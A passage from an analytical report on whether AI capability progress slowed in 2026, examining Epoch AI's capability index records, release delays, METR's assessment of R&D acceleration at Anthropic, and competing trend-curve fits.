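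In September the record rose to 165 and then, with GPT-6 Astra, to 167. Astra scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro had 133 days earlier, and the trend implied a gain of 5.1 points over that time. The two scores come from slightly different editions of the index, so the close match is partly luck, but most of the apparent shortfall disappeared within days.

Growth rates measured over a flat spell or a jump are equally poor guides to the underlying pace, because they depend on when the measurement starts and stops. The gain between late April and the end of August 2026 was equivalent to about 2 points a year. The next big step came with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Coming 67 days after Astra, it scored five points more in the same edition of the index, a rate of 27 points a year.

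### What Epoch AI's prediction interval tests

Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the score that the next record-setting model should have if the trend continues. It fits a straight line to the 13 records since o1-mini, then refits the line in each of 500 bootstrap samples of the index, because errors in the scores make the line uncertain. It also estimates the typical scatter of individual records around the line in each sample, and calculates the interval from the two sources of uncertainty combined.

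On 17 September 2026 the line is at 165.8 and the interval runs from 162.5 to 171.5. The lower limit rises by about a quarter of a point a week, and by that date it had reached Fable 5's score, the June record. A model released after about 17 September that only matched that record would have fallen below the interval. Astra came out two weeks earlier and scored well inside it.

The interval applies to a model that sets a record on the date in question, so a standing record that falls below the lower limit is not by itself a sign that growth has slowed. The line passes through the points where the record has just risen. Between those points the line keeps rising while the record stays flat, so the record falls behind even if growth is perfectly steady. On an average day between September 2024 and June 2026, the record was 32 days old, and the line had risen by a little over a point in that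 time.

In autumn 2025, the alarm would have sounded for four weeks during what turned out to be normal growth. GPT-5 Pro's record of 150.3 was inside the interval when the model came out, but the lower limit had passed it by about 20 October and was more than a point above it on 17 November. In the longer spell of 2026, the alarm would never have sounded, because GPT-5.5 Pro started that spell 1.6 points above the line.

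The interval becomes a fair test when a new record arrives. If the first model to beat Fable 5 had come out on 15 October with a score of 163, it would have fallen below that date's lower limit of 163.5. This would have been some evidence of a slowdown, because the new record would have come late and been only a small improvement. It would not have been proof, since about one record-setter in twenty should fall below the interval even if nothing has changed.

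### Measurement error at the top of the staircase

A rise of 0.8 points is also small compared with the error in the scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of growth at the trend rate, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true difference between the models could be anywhere from about −3.6 to 5.1 points. The actual uncertainty is smaller because the scores share some errors, but they still cannot show whether Fable 5 was a small step, a normal one or no step at all.

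Errors in the scores tend to make records last longer. A record is the highest of many uncertain scores, so the model that holds it is more likely than most to have been overestimated. A later model has to beat the whole score, including any overestimate. If scores rise by 14 points a year, an overestimate of one point makes the record last about 26 days longer. The effect is strongest when several models are close together at the top, as they were in the summer of 2026.

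Revisions to the index can be as large as the changes under discussion. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. In the September data, Fable 5 is at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is at 161.7. Revisions alone had raised the record by about a point and a half, roughly twice as much as new releases raised it between late April and the end of August.

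Scores also arrive after a model's release, because someone first has to run the tests and publish the results. A post reproduced by ProPakistani announced Fable 5's record on 16 June, a week after the model's release. Epoch AI says it is most likely still trying to obtain enough results when a model that readers care about has no score. It enters each model under its release date, so the last few weeks of a flat spell may disappear from the chart as late scores are added.

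### How far a flat spell should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a flat spell should change the odds that progress has slowed. The new odds are the odds before the spell times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a spell after a slowdown divided by its probability under steady growth. If the ratio is 1, the spell is no evidence either way.

The following example rests on four assumptions:

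- Either growth has continued at 14 points a year, or it fell to about a third of that when the spell began.
- A spell counts as flat for as long as the record has risen by no more than one point.
- Larger rises come at random times. They come every two months on average under steady growth, close to the 65 days in the data, and every six months after a slowdown.
- Before the spell, the reader thought a slowdown had a probability of 10%. The last column shows the result for a more sceptical reader, who started at 30%.

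If larger rises arrive at random, the probability of seeing none in t months is e^(−t/2) under steady growth and e^(−t/6) after a slowdown, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a slowdown is e^(t/3).

| Length of flat spell | Probability under steady growth | Probability after a slowdown | Likelihood ratio | Slowdown, starting from 10% | Slowdown, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 61% | 2.7 | 23% | 54% |
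| 6 months | 5% | 37% | 7.4 | 45% | 76% |
| 12 months | 0.2% | 14% | 55 | 86% | 96% |

After three flat months, the first reader should suspect a slowdown somewhat more but still be fairly confident that growth has continued. After six months, the two explanations are about equally likely. After twelve months, both readers should believe that growth has slowed.

The weakest assumption is that the timing is random. In the data, four of the nine waits for a larger rise lasted more than three months, or 44%, compared with 22% in the table. Using 44% reduces the likelihood ratio for three months to about 1.4, and the first reader would go from 10% to only 13%. But none of the nine waits reached four months. Developers seem to release models more regularly than they would by chance, so six flat months would probably be stronger evidence than the table indicates, though nine waits are too few to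 determine how much stronger.

People also tend to ask whether AI has plateaued when the record is flat. Under the assumptions above, a year and a half of steady growth has about a 96% chance of including at least one flat spell of three months. A commentator who waits for a flat spell and then treats it as a surprise gives it too much weight.

Long spells would be likely too if developers held back their best models. Suppose the first reader also gives this a probability of 10%, and that it would lengthen the waits as much as a slowdown would. After six flat months, a slowdown and a delay in releases would each have a probability of 32%, and steady growth would have 35%. The record alone could not distinguish a slowdown from a delay in releases, however long it stood.

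By the end of August 2026, the record had stood for a little over four months, long enough to raise the first reader's estimated chance of a slowdown from 10% to about 32%. Then, in September, Astra scored 167. If progress had slowed to a third of the old pace, the record should have been around 163.5 by then. A reader who had become worried over the summer therefore had good reason to return most of the way to their earlier estimate.

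### How quickly a change of pace would show

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration in capability. They used simulated data so that they would know its true date and size. Simulated capability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. The researchers scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores away from the extremes.

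They then estimated capabilities from the scores, as for real models, and fitted a line with a single bend to the frontier models, estimating the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted the bend as an acceleration if the slope after it was more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise, it found a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models had sped up. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were hardly any easier to find, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models had accelerated, as might happen if only one developer made a breakthrough.

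This speed brings many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, about the same as three flat months in the example above. Ho and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging changes that deserve a closer look. In the real data, the largest change of pace it found was in April 2024, when growth became 1.95 times as fast. The method would not have reported this change, because its threshold was 2.

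These tests covered only accelerations, and slowdowns are probably harder to detect. If growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the record is 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. If growth halves to 7, the record is only 1.75 points below the trend after three months and takes six months to fall 3.5 points below it. A slowdown also produces fewer new records, which leaves less data for fitting the new slope. A complete halt would open a gap as fast as a doubling does, but for the first few months it would look like an ordinary wait for the next release.

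## Released, restricted and internal models

A record can stand for months because developers have nothing better or because they have not released a better model. The public frontier is the best capability among models that outsiders can use and test. The internal frontier is the best capability among all existing models, including those that only a developer's staff can use. The release delay is the time from when a developer has a model to when the public can use it.

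If the release delay stayed constant, the public frontier would follow the same path as the internal one, only later. A growing delay makes progress look slower than it is, and a shrinking delay makes it look faster.

### How a changing delay distorts the public record

Let C(t) be the capability of the internal frontier at time t, and L(t) the release delay at that time. The best public model is then as capable as the internal frontier was L(t) earlier:

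public frontier at time t = C(t − L(t))

The chain rule of calculus gives its growth rate:

growth of the public frontier = C′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

Here C′ is the rate at which internal capability grows, and L′ is how many months the delay lengthens each calendar month. If the delay is constant, L′ is zero and the public frontier grows as fast as the internal one did L months earlier. If the delay lengthens by half a month every month, the public frontier grows at half that rate, and if it lengthens by a full month, the public frontier doesn't grow at all.

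In this invented example, internal capability rises steadily by 14 points a year, or just under 1.2 points a month. The delay grows from two months to five over the first three months, stays at five for the next three, and drops back to two in the seventh month.

| Month | Internal frontier | Release delay (months) | Public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 2 | 157.7 |
| 1 | 161.2 | 3 | 157.7 |
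| 2 | 162.3 | 4 | 157.7 |
| 3 | 163.5 | 5 | 157.7 |
| 4 | 164.7 | 5 | 158.8 |
| 5 | 165.8 | 5 | 160.0 |
| 6 | 167.0 | 5 | 161.2 |
| 7 | 168.2 | 2 | 165.8 |

Someone who saw only the last column would report a plateau, then a return to normal, then a month of progress at four times the usual speed, even though internal progress continued at the same rate throughout. Both frontiers gain 8.2 points over the seven months because the delay is as long at the end as it was at the start.

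The same arithmetic applies to ordinary gaps between releases. The best public model gets a month older every month, so L′ is one until the next release. The long-run trend slows only if the delay keeps growing from one release to the next.

This limits how much a delay can explain. To keep the record flat for a year while capability grew by 14 points, developers would have to lengthen the delay by a year and withhold a model as far ahead of the public one as GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of o3. Every developer with a model above the record would have to withhold it, since a single release would raise the record.

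A shrinking release delay can hide a slowdown only until the delay reaches zero. Suppose capability growth fell from 14 points a year to 10. Developers could keep the public frontier rising by 14 points a year if they shortened the delay by 0.4 months every month, but this would eliminate a five-month delay in about a year.

OpenAI's o3 shows the effect in real data. Epoch AI lists the model's publication date as 20 December 2024 and the release date of the version it scores as 16 April 2025. For most of the 117 days in between, o1 held the record at 142.7, although OpenAI had already announced o3, which would score 147.1. The December version may have been somewhat weaker, since OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it. Even so, one of the long flat spells in the record was at least partly due to the delay in releasing a model that already existed.

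### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. The table Epoch AI published in September does not include it. The highest-scoring Claude model the table lists for that April is Opus 4.7, with a score of 155.9.

The index cannot show how much the missing row matters, and METR's lower bound for the model's time horizon does not settle it either. Anthropic's public scores suggest that its releases may have lagged behind its capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 when it came out on 28 May, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 twelve days later. A company's capability does not normally grow by almost five points in twelve days, but its best public score can rise that fast when a delayed model is released. However, Fable and Opus are separate product lines, so the increase could instead reflect a difference between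 the two products.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and later suspended it temporarily. During the suspension, the record score overstated what the public could use, because a record doesn't fall when people lose access to the best model. The error was small, because GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited group of organisations on 3 September. Anyone compiling an index has to choose which stage to use as the release date. The choice hardly affects the trend when the stages are days apart, but it would have mattered for a model like Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

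On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. If that model was better than Astra, OpenAI's release delay began to lengthen then. The record still rose in November because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. When one developer withholds a model, that can keep the record flat only until a competitor catches up.

### Delayed releases and paused training

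Shelving a finished model does not change the internal frontier, because the developer's staff may still use the model, including to build the next one. Pausing training does stop capability from growing. The difference matters for the public debate of autumn 2026, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He was asking for slower growth in C(t), which longer release delays would not bring about.

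Suppose every leading developer stopped improving its models for two months, and the release delay was a constant three months. The public frontier would keep rising for three months after the pause began, as models from before the pause came out. It would then be flat for two months, starting a month after work had resumed. A commentator might mistakenly attribute the flat period to events at that time.

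A release delay and a pause in progress also affect the record differently afterwards. After a delay, the record returns to its old trend once the models come out, while after a pause, growth resumes from a lower point. At 14 points a year, a two-month pause leaves the record 2.3 points below the old trend until progress speeds up. Astra's arrival in September brought the record back to about the old trend, which fits a delay or an ordinary wait better than a long pause. A short pause would not have been visible, because two weeks without progress would leave the record only about half a point below the trend, well within the margin of error of any one model.

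### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence about a developer's most capable internal models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR set out to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether bottlenecks would soon stop it.

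METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The blogger thezvi, who quotes METR's description at length, reports that the information available to the team included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic's methods turned that computing power into capability, and forecasts for a future model.

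METR did not test the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says METR neither requested nor received access to them, so it based its estimates on scores that Anthropic produced.

Three of the models had the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR's assessment appeared, but outsiders cannot tell from the codenames whether it was one of the three. The delay between the end of training and release was about four months if it was Model 2, and one or two months if it was Model 4. At 14 points a year, outsiders' estimates of the internal frontier's lead at that time could therefore differ by up to about three and a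 half points.

#### The 1.9-fold acceleration

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which can include models that Epoch AI has never been able to test. To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR dated each unreleased model to the day most Anthropic employees gained access to it. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

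Growth after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted by Scripps News, gave the example that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress over the past year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025.

Shortly before, Anthropic had published a lower acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The gap between the two numbers is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so it supports a continuation of the faster growth in the newest models more than it supports a further speed-up.

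Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. It also doesn't cover uncertainty about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks. Different assumptions about that distribution gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would be barely distinguishable from steady growth.

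When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower number is a reason not to generalize from Anthropic's acceleration to the whole field.

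#### The overall estimate of about two

METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project believed that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgement rather than a calculated interval, and the team did not fully agree on it.

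METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Taken literally, if the pace of Anthropic's progress doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times what it was before. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor, according to Brinsa, and the staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

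In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees gave much higher estimates for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A person who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run, and the idea may turn out to be useless.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. If the finding is right, it is evidence against a coming plateau at Anthropic. Unlike a benchmark record, it does not depend on which models the company has released.

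#### How much the redactions matter

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them, but not what the removed passages contained. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress and the details about bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the argument from the index but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

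METR had some incentive to be lenient, as it acknowledged, because a critical evaluator may not be invited back. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But Brinsa reports that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and METR publicly criticized the redactions, which an evaluator eager to please would be unlikely to do. thezvi infers from the redactions that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them.

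METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI focuses on tasks with easily verified results, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate had been 20% higher than the measured baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

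Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which is more likely to have hidden part of an acceleration than to have created the appearance of one.

### One step or a faster rate

thezvi describes a different reading of the same period, though he was always sceptical of it. Someone who considers only public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate of progress before and after it was the same.

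Telling a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress requires scores from later models. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year, and one year a breakthrough adds 5 more. Its growth that year is 1.5 times the old rate. If the jump was a one-off, the company gains 10 points the next year, and its average over the two years falls to 1.25 times the old rate. If the rate rose by half, it gains 15 points again.

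Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models were fairly consistent with the single jump until the summer of 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it rose by 16 points a year, only 1.3 times as fast. Fable 5 alone raised the rate since Sonnet 4.5 to 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored slightly lower than Fable 5.

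METR had newer data. The latest unreleased models changed both the numbers and their interpretation. According to Brinsa, they made a lasting change in rate more plausible than a one-time jump, and thezvi thinks they rule out a one-time jump.

Some public evidence arrived soon afterwards. Astra gained two points between Epoch AI's September and November editions. Adjusted for that change, Fable 5.2 is nine or ten points above Fable 5, which was five months older. The old rate of 13 points a year would have produced a gain of between five and six points in that time. The result supports METR's interpretation, but it mixes two editions of the index and depends on one model, which could be a second jump.

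### Other ways that access changes scores

A model's score also depends on what its developer lets evaluators do with it. For example, developers add safety filters that refuse dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model, and these filters sometimes react to harmless test questions about chemistry, biology or computer security.

Suppose a model would score 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, but its safeguards refuse 5% of the questions. The score drops to 85.5%, which lowers the capability inferred from that benchmark by about four points. If the safeguards instead send a tenth of the questions to an older model that answers 60% of them correctly, the score is 87% and inferred capability falls by three points. The effect on a composite index is smaller, since most of its tests contain few sensitive questions. Safeguards bias the trend only if they become stricter over time, because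 newer models then lose more points than older ones and progress looks slower than it is.

The ECI uses a model's best results from any effort setting, so a user who chooses low effort to save money gets weaker performance than the score reflects. Using the best results is right for measuring what models can do, but the index's trend then includes any increase in the computing time that evaluators are willing to pay for.

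OpenAI's costly Pro modes are an exception, because Epoch AI scores them as separate models. They account for five of the thirteen records from o1-mini to Fable 5. Without them, the record would have been 158.7 when GPT-5.5 came out in late April 2026, and Fable 5 would have raised it by 3.8 points in June instead of 0.8. Excluding the Pro modes therefore removes much of that summer's long flat spell.

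The advantage of a Pro mode is uncertain. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points above GPT-5.5 in Epoch AI's September data but only 1.1 points above it in another edition. Few evaluators run such an expensive mode on many tests, which may partly explain the difference.

Evaluators can test only the models that developers let them use. Epoch AI's data include test entries for "pre-release" versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggests that it sometimes gets access before the public. Early access shortens the wait for a score but provides no information about models that a developer doesn't intend to release soon. Publicly known systems can also lack a score. The same data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, published in May 2026, as "Unreleased", with no capability score.

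### Open-weight models as a further tier

Open-weight models score below the closed models that companies sell. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months and eight points behind the closed frontier on average, according to Epoch AI. The lag in months is shorter than an eight-point gap would usually imply because the record rose faster than usual for part of this time. At the usual 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the record gained 11 points, or about 21 a year, and at that rate eight points take between four and five months.

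Kimi K2.6 is a typical example of how open-weight models trail closed ones. Moonshot released it with open weights on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.0. Closed models had passed that score five months earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro.

Open weights are useful for judging a plateau because developers cannot withdraw them, so evaluators can run the same model years later on a new benchmark, without a company's filters. Open-weight models also limit how long restricted releases could keep the public record flat. If every closed developer stopped releasing better models and open-weight developers kept gaining 14 points a year, open-weight models would reach the old record in about seven months and then start setting new ones. That estimate is too short if open-weight models are trained so heavily for benchmarks that their scores overstate their capabilities, or if their developers depend on learning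 from the closed models.

The gap between open-weight models and the best released closed models can narrow because closed-model companies slow down or because they don't release their best models. The size of the gap alone doesn't reveal the cause. Open-weight models can show that progress continues somewhere, but not what is happening inside the companies ahead of them.

### What disclosure would settle

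Outsiders could separate most of these causes if developers published a few dates for every frontier model, along with scores for unreleased models on a common set of tests. The most useful dates are when training ended and when most staff, selected partners and the public each got access. Together, the dates and scores would show both the internal frontier and the release delay.

| Cause of a flat public record | Scores of internal models | Release delay |
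|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Rise more slowly | Roughly constant |
| Models held back | Keep rising at the old rate | Lengthens |
| Paused training | Stop rising, then resume | Roughly constant |
| Stricter safeguards | Keep rising in tests without safeguards | Roughly constant |

To detect stricter safeguards, evaluators would also need to know how many test questions a model refused or passed on. They would need to know when any training pause began and ended and how much of the company's work it covered, because noise in the scores could hide the effect of a brief pause.

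Developers have a reason to withhold some of this information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a serious objection to publishing training methods, but a much weaker one to publishing dates and one composite score per model. Those would show competitors how fast Anthropic is moving without revealing its methods, and Anthropic has already let METR publish the 1.9 figure.

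A company's public summary is a poor substitute for the private version of its report. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers could have taken the public statement, though not false, to mean a much lower factor, such as 1.3.

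The same risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach that view only because it had seen private data.

McCandlish promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress. Even a complete report would cover only one company. METR's assessment does not cover OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the capabilities of the field's best internal models, and the delay before such models are released, remain unknown.

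## The pace of progress since 2023

Over several years, the gaps between individual releases matter less, and the dispute is about the shape of the whole series. Steady growth should produce one straight line, and a single increase in pace should produce two, the later one steeper. Continuing acceleration would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. If progress instead followed an S-shaped curve and had passed its midpoint, the gains would already be shrinking.

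The table divides the ECI record into periods. The first four rows use Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. The last row overlaps with the fourth and uses the November edition, in which GPT-5 also scores 150.

| Period | From | To | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 – Feb 2024 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Feb 2024 – Sep 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | o1-mini | 10.1 | 19 |
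| Sep 2024 – Aug 2025 | o1-mini | GPT-5 | 13.4 | 15 |
| Aug 2025 – Jun 2026 | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Aug 2025 – Nov 2026 | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 | 19 |

The record rose by 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Fable 5. So up to June 2026, there was no sign that progress was still accelerating or that it was levelling off, as it would near the top of an S-curve. The last row of the table shows a faster rate, but the period it covers ends with a jump, which raises the average.

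A single straight line fits the records badly. The best-fitting line through all 18 records up to Fable 5 rises by 13.6 points a year, but it puts GPT-4 at 117, nine points below its score and below its 90% interval. It also overestimates GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about four points each.

However, almost all of that misfit comes from GPT-4, the only record before 2024. The other 17 records lie within about three points of a single line that rises 16 points a year. Someone who had only these scores and suspected that GPT-4's was too high could reasonably deny that the pace ever changed. That suspicion is plausible, because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, four points lower than the March version.

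Evidence for a slow early period therefore has to come from older models. Epoch AI's analyses of December 2025 and April 2026 both included models from before 2023, and the April analysis did so by adding GPT-3.5 from March 2022. The public index has no score for that model, but a GPT-3.5 version from June 2023 scores 113. If the original was equally good, the record rose by about 7 points a year between March 2022 and February 2024, half the later pace. If the original was weaker, the early pace was faster and closer to the later one.

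### Placing the break by date or by type of model

In December 2025 Epoch AI fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, whose date it estimated from the data. The bend fell in April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. In September 2026 Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. The non-reasoning line covers the ten records that those models set among their own kind, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line covers the 13 records from o1-mini onwards and rises by 14 points a year.

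The choice between connected and separate lines makes little difference to forecasts, since 14 and 15 points a year are nearly the same, but it changes the account of what happened. Only separate lines can show a sudden jump, because connected lines must meet at the bend. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 while the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. If the separate lines are right, reasoning brought a one-off gain of almost five points as well as faster growth. A connected line has to steepen early to reach the higher level in time, which may be why its bend falls five months before the first reasoning models.

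The two accounts also differ on non-reasoning models. If reasoning training was the whole cause, these models should have kept improving at their old pace. Instead, their highest score rose by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, after rising by 0.3 points the year before. GPT-4's doubtful score may explain part of this, and whatever improved reasoning models may also have helped the others. Epoch AI concedes that the division isn't clear-cut, because several changes came within a few months of one another: developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power to answer each question.

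Epoch AI sorts models into reasoning and non-reasoning partly by date. It counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two types can therefore be compared side by side only between September 2024 and February 2025. By the end of that period, the reasoning line was eight points ahead.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 report is the fullest comparison of trend shapes. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two other indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. For the last two, Epoch AI used results on individual questions, so each question has its own difficulty and slope.

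Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: the single line, the pair of lines for the two types of model, a line with a bend, and five curves that steepen over time. The five range from one that speeds up only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits past data better, even if it is only fitting noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each one to the models released up to some date, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. It mainly compared the curves' typical error over the following six months. To test how fragile the ranking was, Epoch AI also dropped single observations and checked whether a different curve ranked first. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

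Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first version included only record-setting models, and the second included all the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the record on each calendar day, and the fourth connected consecutive records with straight lines. The broad conclusions held in all four.

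The pair of lines forecast best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Capability jumped with reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on any single measure, some of the steepening curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate or rule out continuing acceleration. The two descriptions give similar forecasts over six months but very different ones over five years.

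The WeirdML results showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit them best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change of pace with any confidence.

The report has two limits that its forecasting test can't remove. Epoch AI knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves, whereas a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Also, none of the eight curves is S-shaped. The line with a bend could have captured a clear slowdown by turning downward, but the report did not test whether growth is gradually levelling off.

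### An S-curve past its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the case for that hypothesis. They took METR's estimates for the 15 models that had been at the frontier when they came out, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

time horizon = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁ × d + δ₂))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ values determine how steep the curve is and when it reaches its midpoint. Growth is nearly exponential at first, fastest at the midpoint, and slower after that. METR had also considered a curve of this type but placed its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote.

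An S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential using only data from its early part. In the invented example below, the time horizon doubles at every step on the exponential, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Step | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 6 | 50 | 33 |
| 7 | 100 | 50 |
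| 8 | 200 | 67 |

The curves differ by about a tenth or less through the first four steps. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so measurement error would hide a difference that small. The curves separate clearly only near the midpoint, at step 7, and by then growth has already slowed.

The fitting method also matters. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising squared errors in the time horizons themselves. A 10% error is then 12 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon but 24 seconds for one with a four-minute horizon like GPT-4's. After squaring, the first error counts 900 times as much as the second. The curve's midpoint therefore depends almost entirely on a few models from 2025.

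Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve fits much better by this measure. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR did not try to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair.

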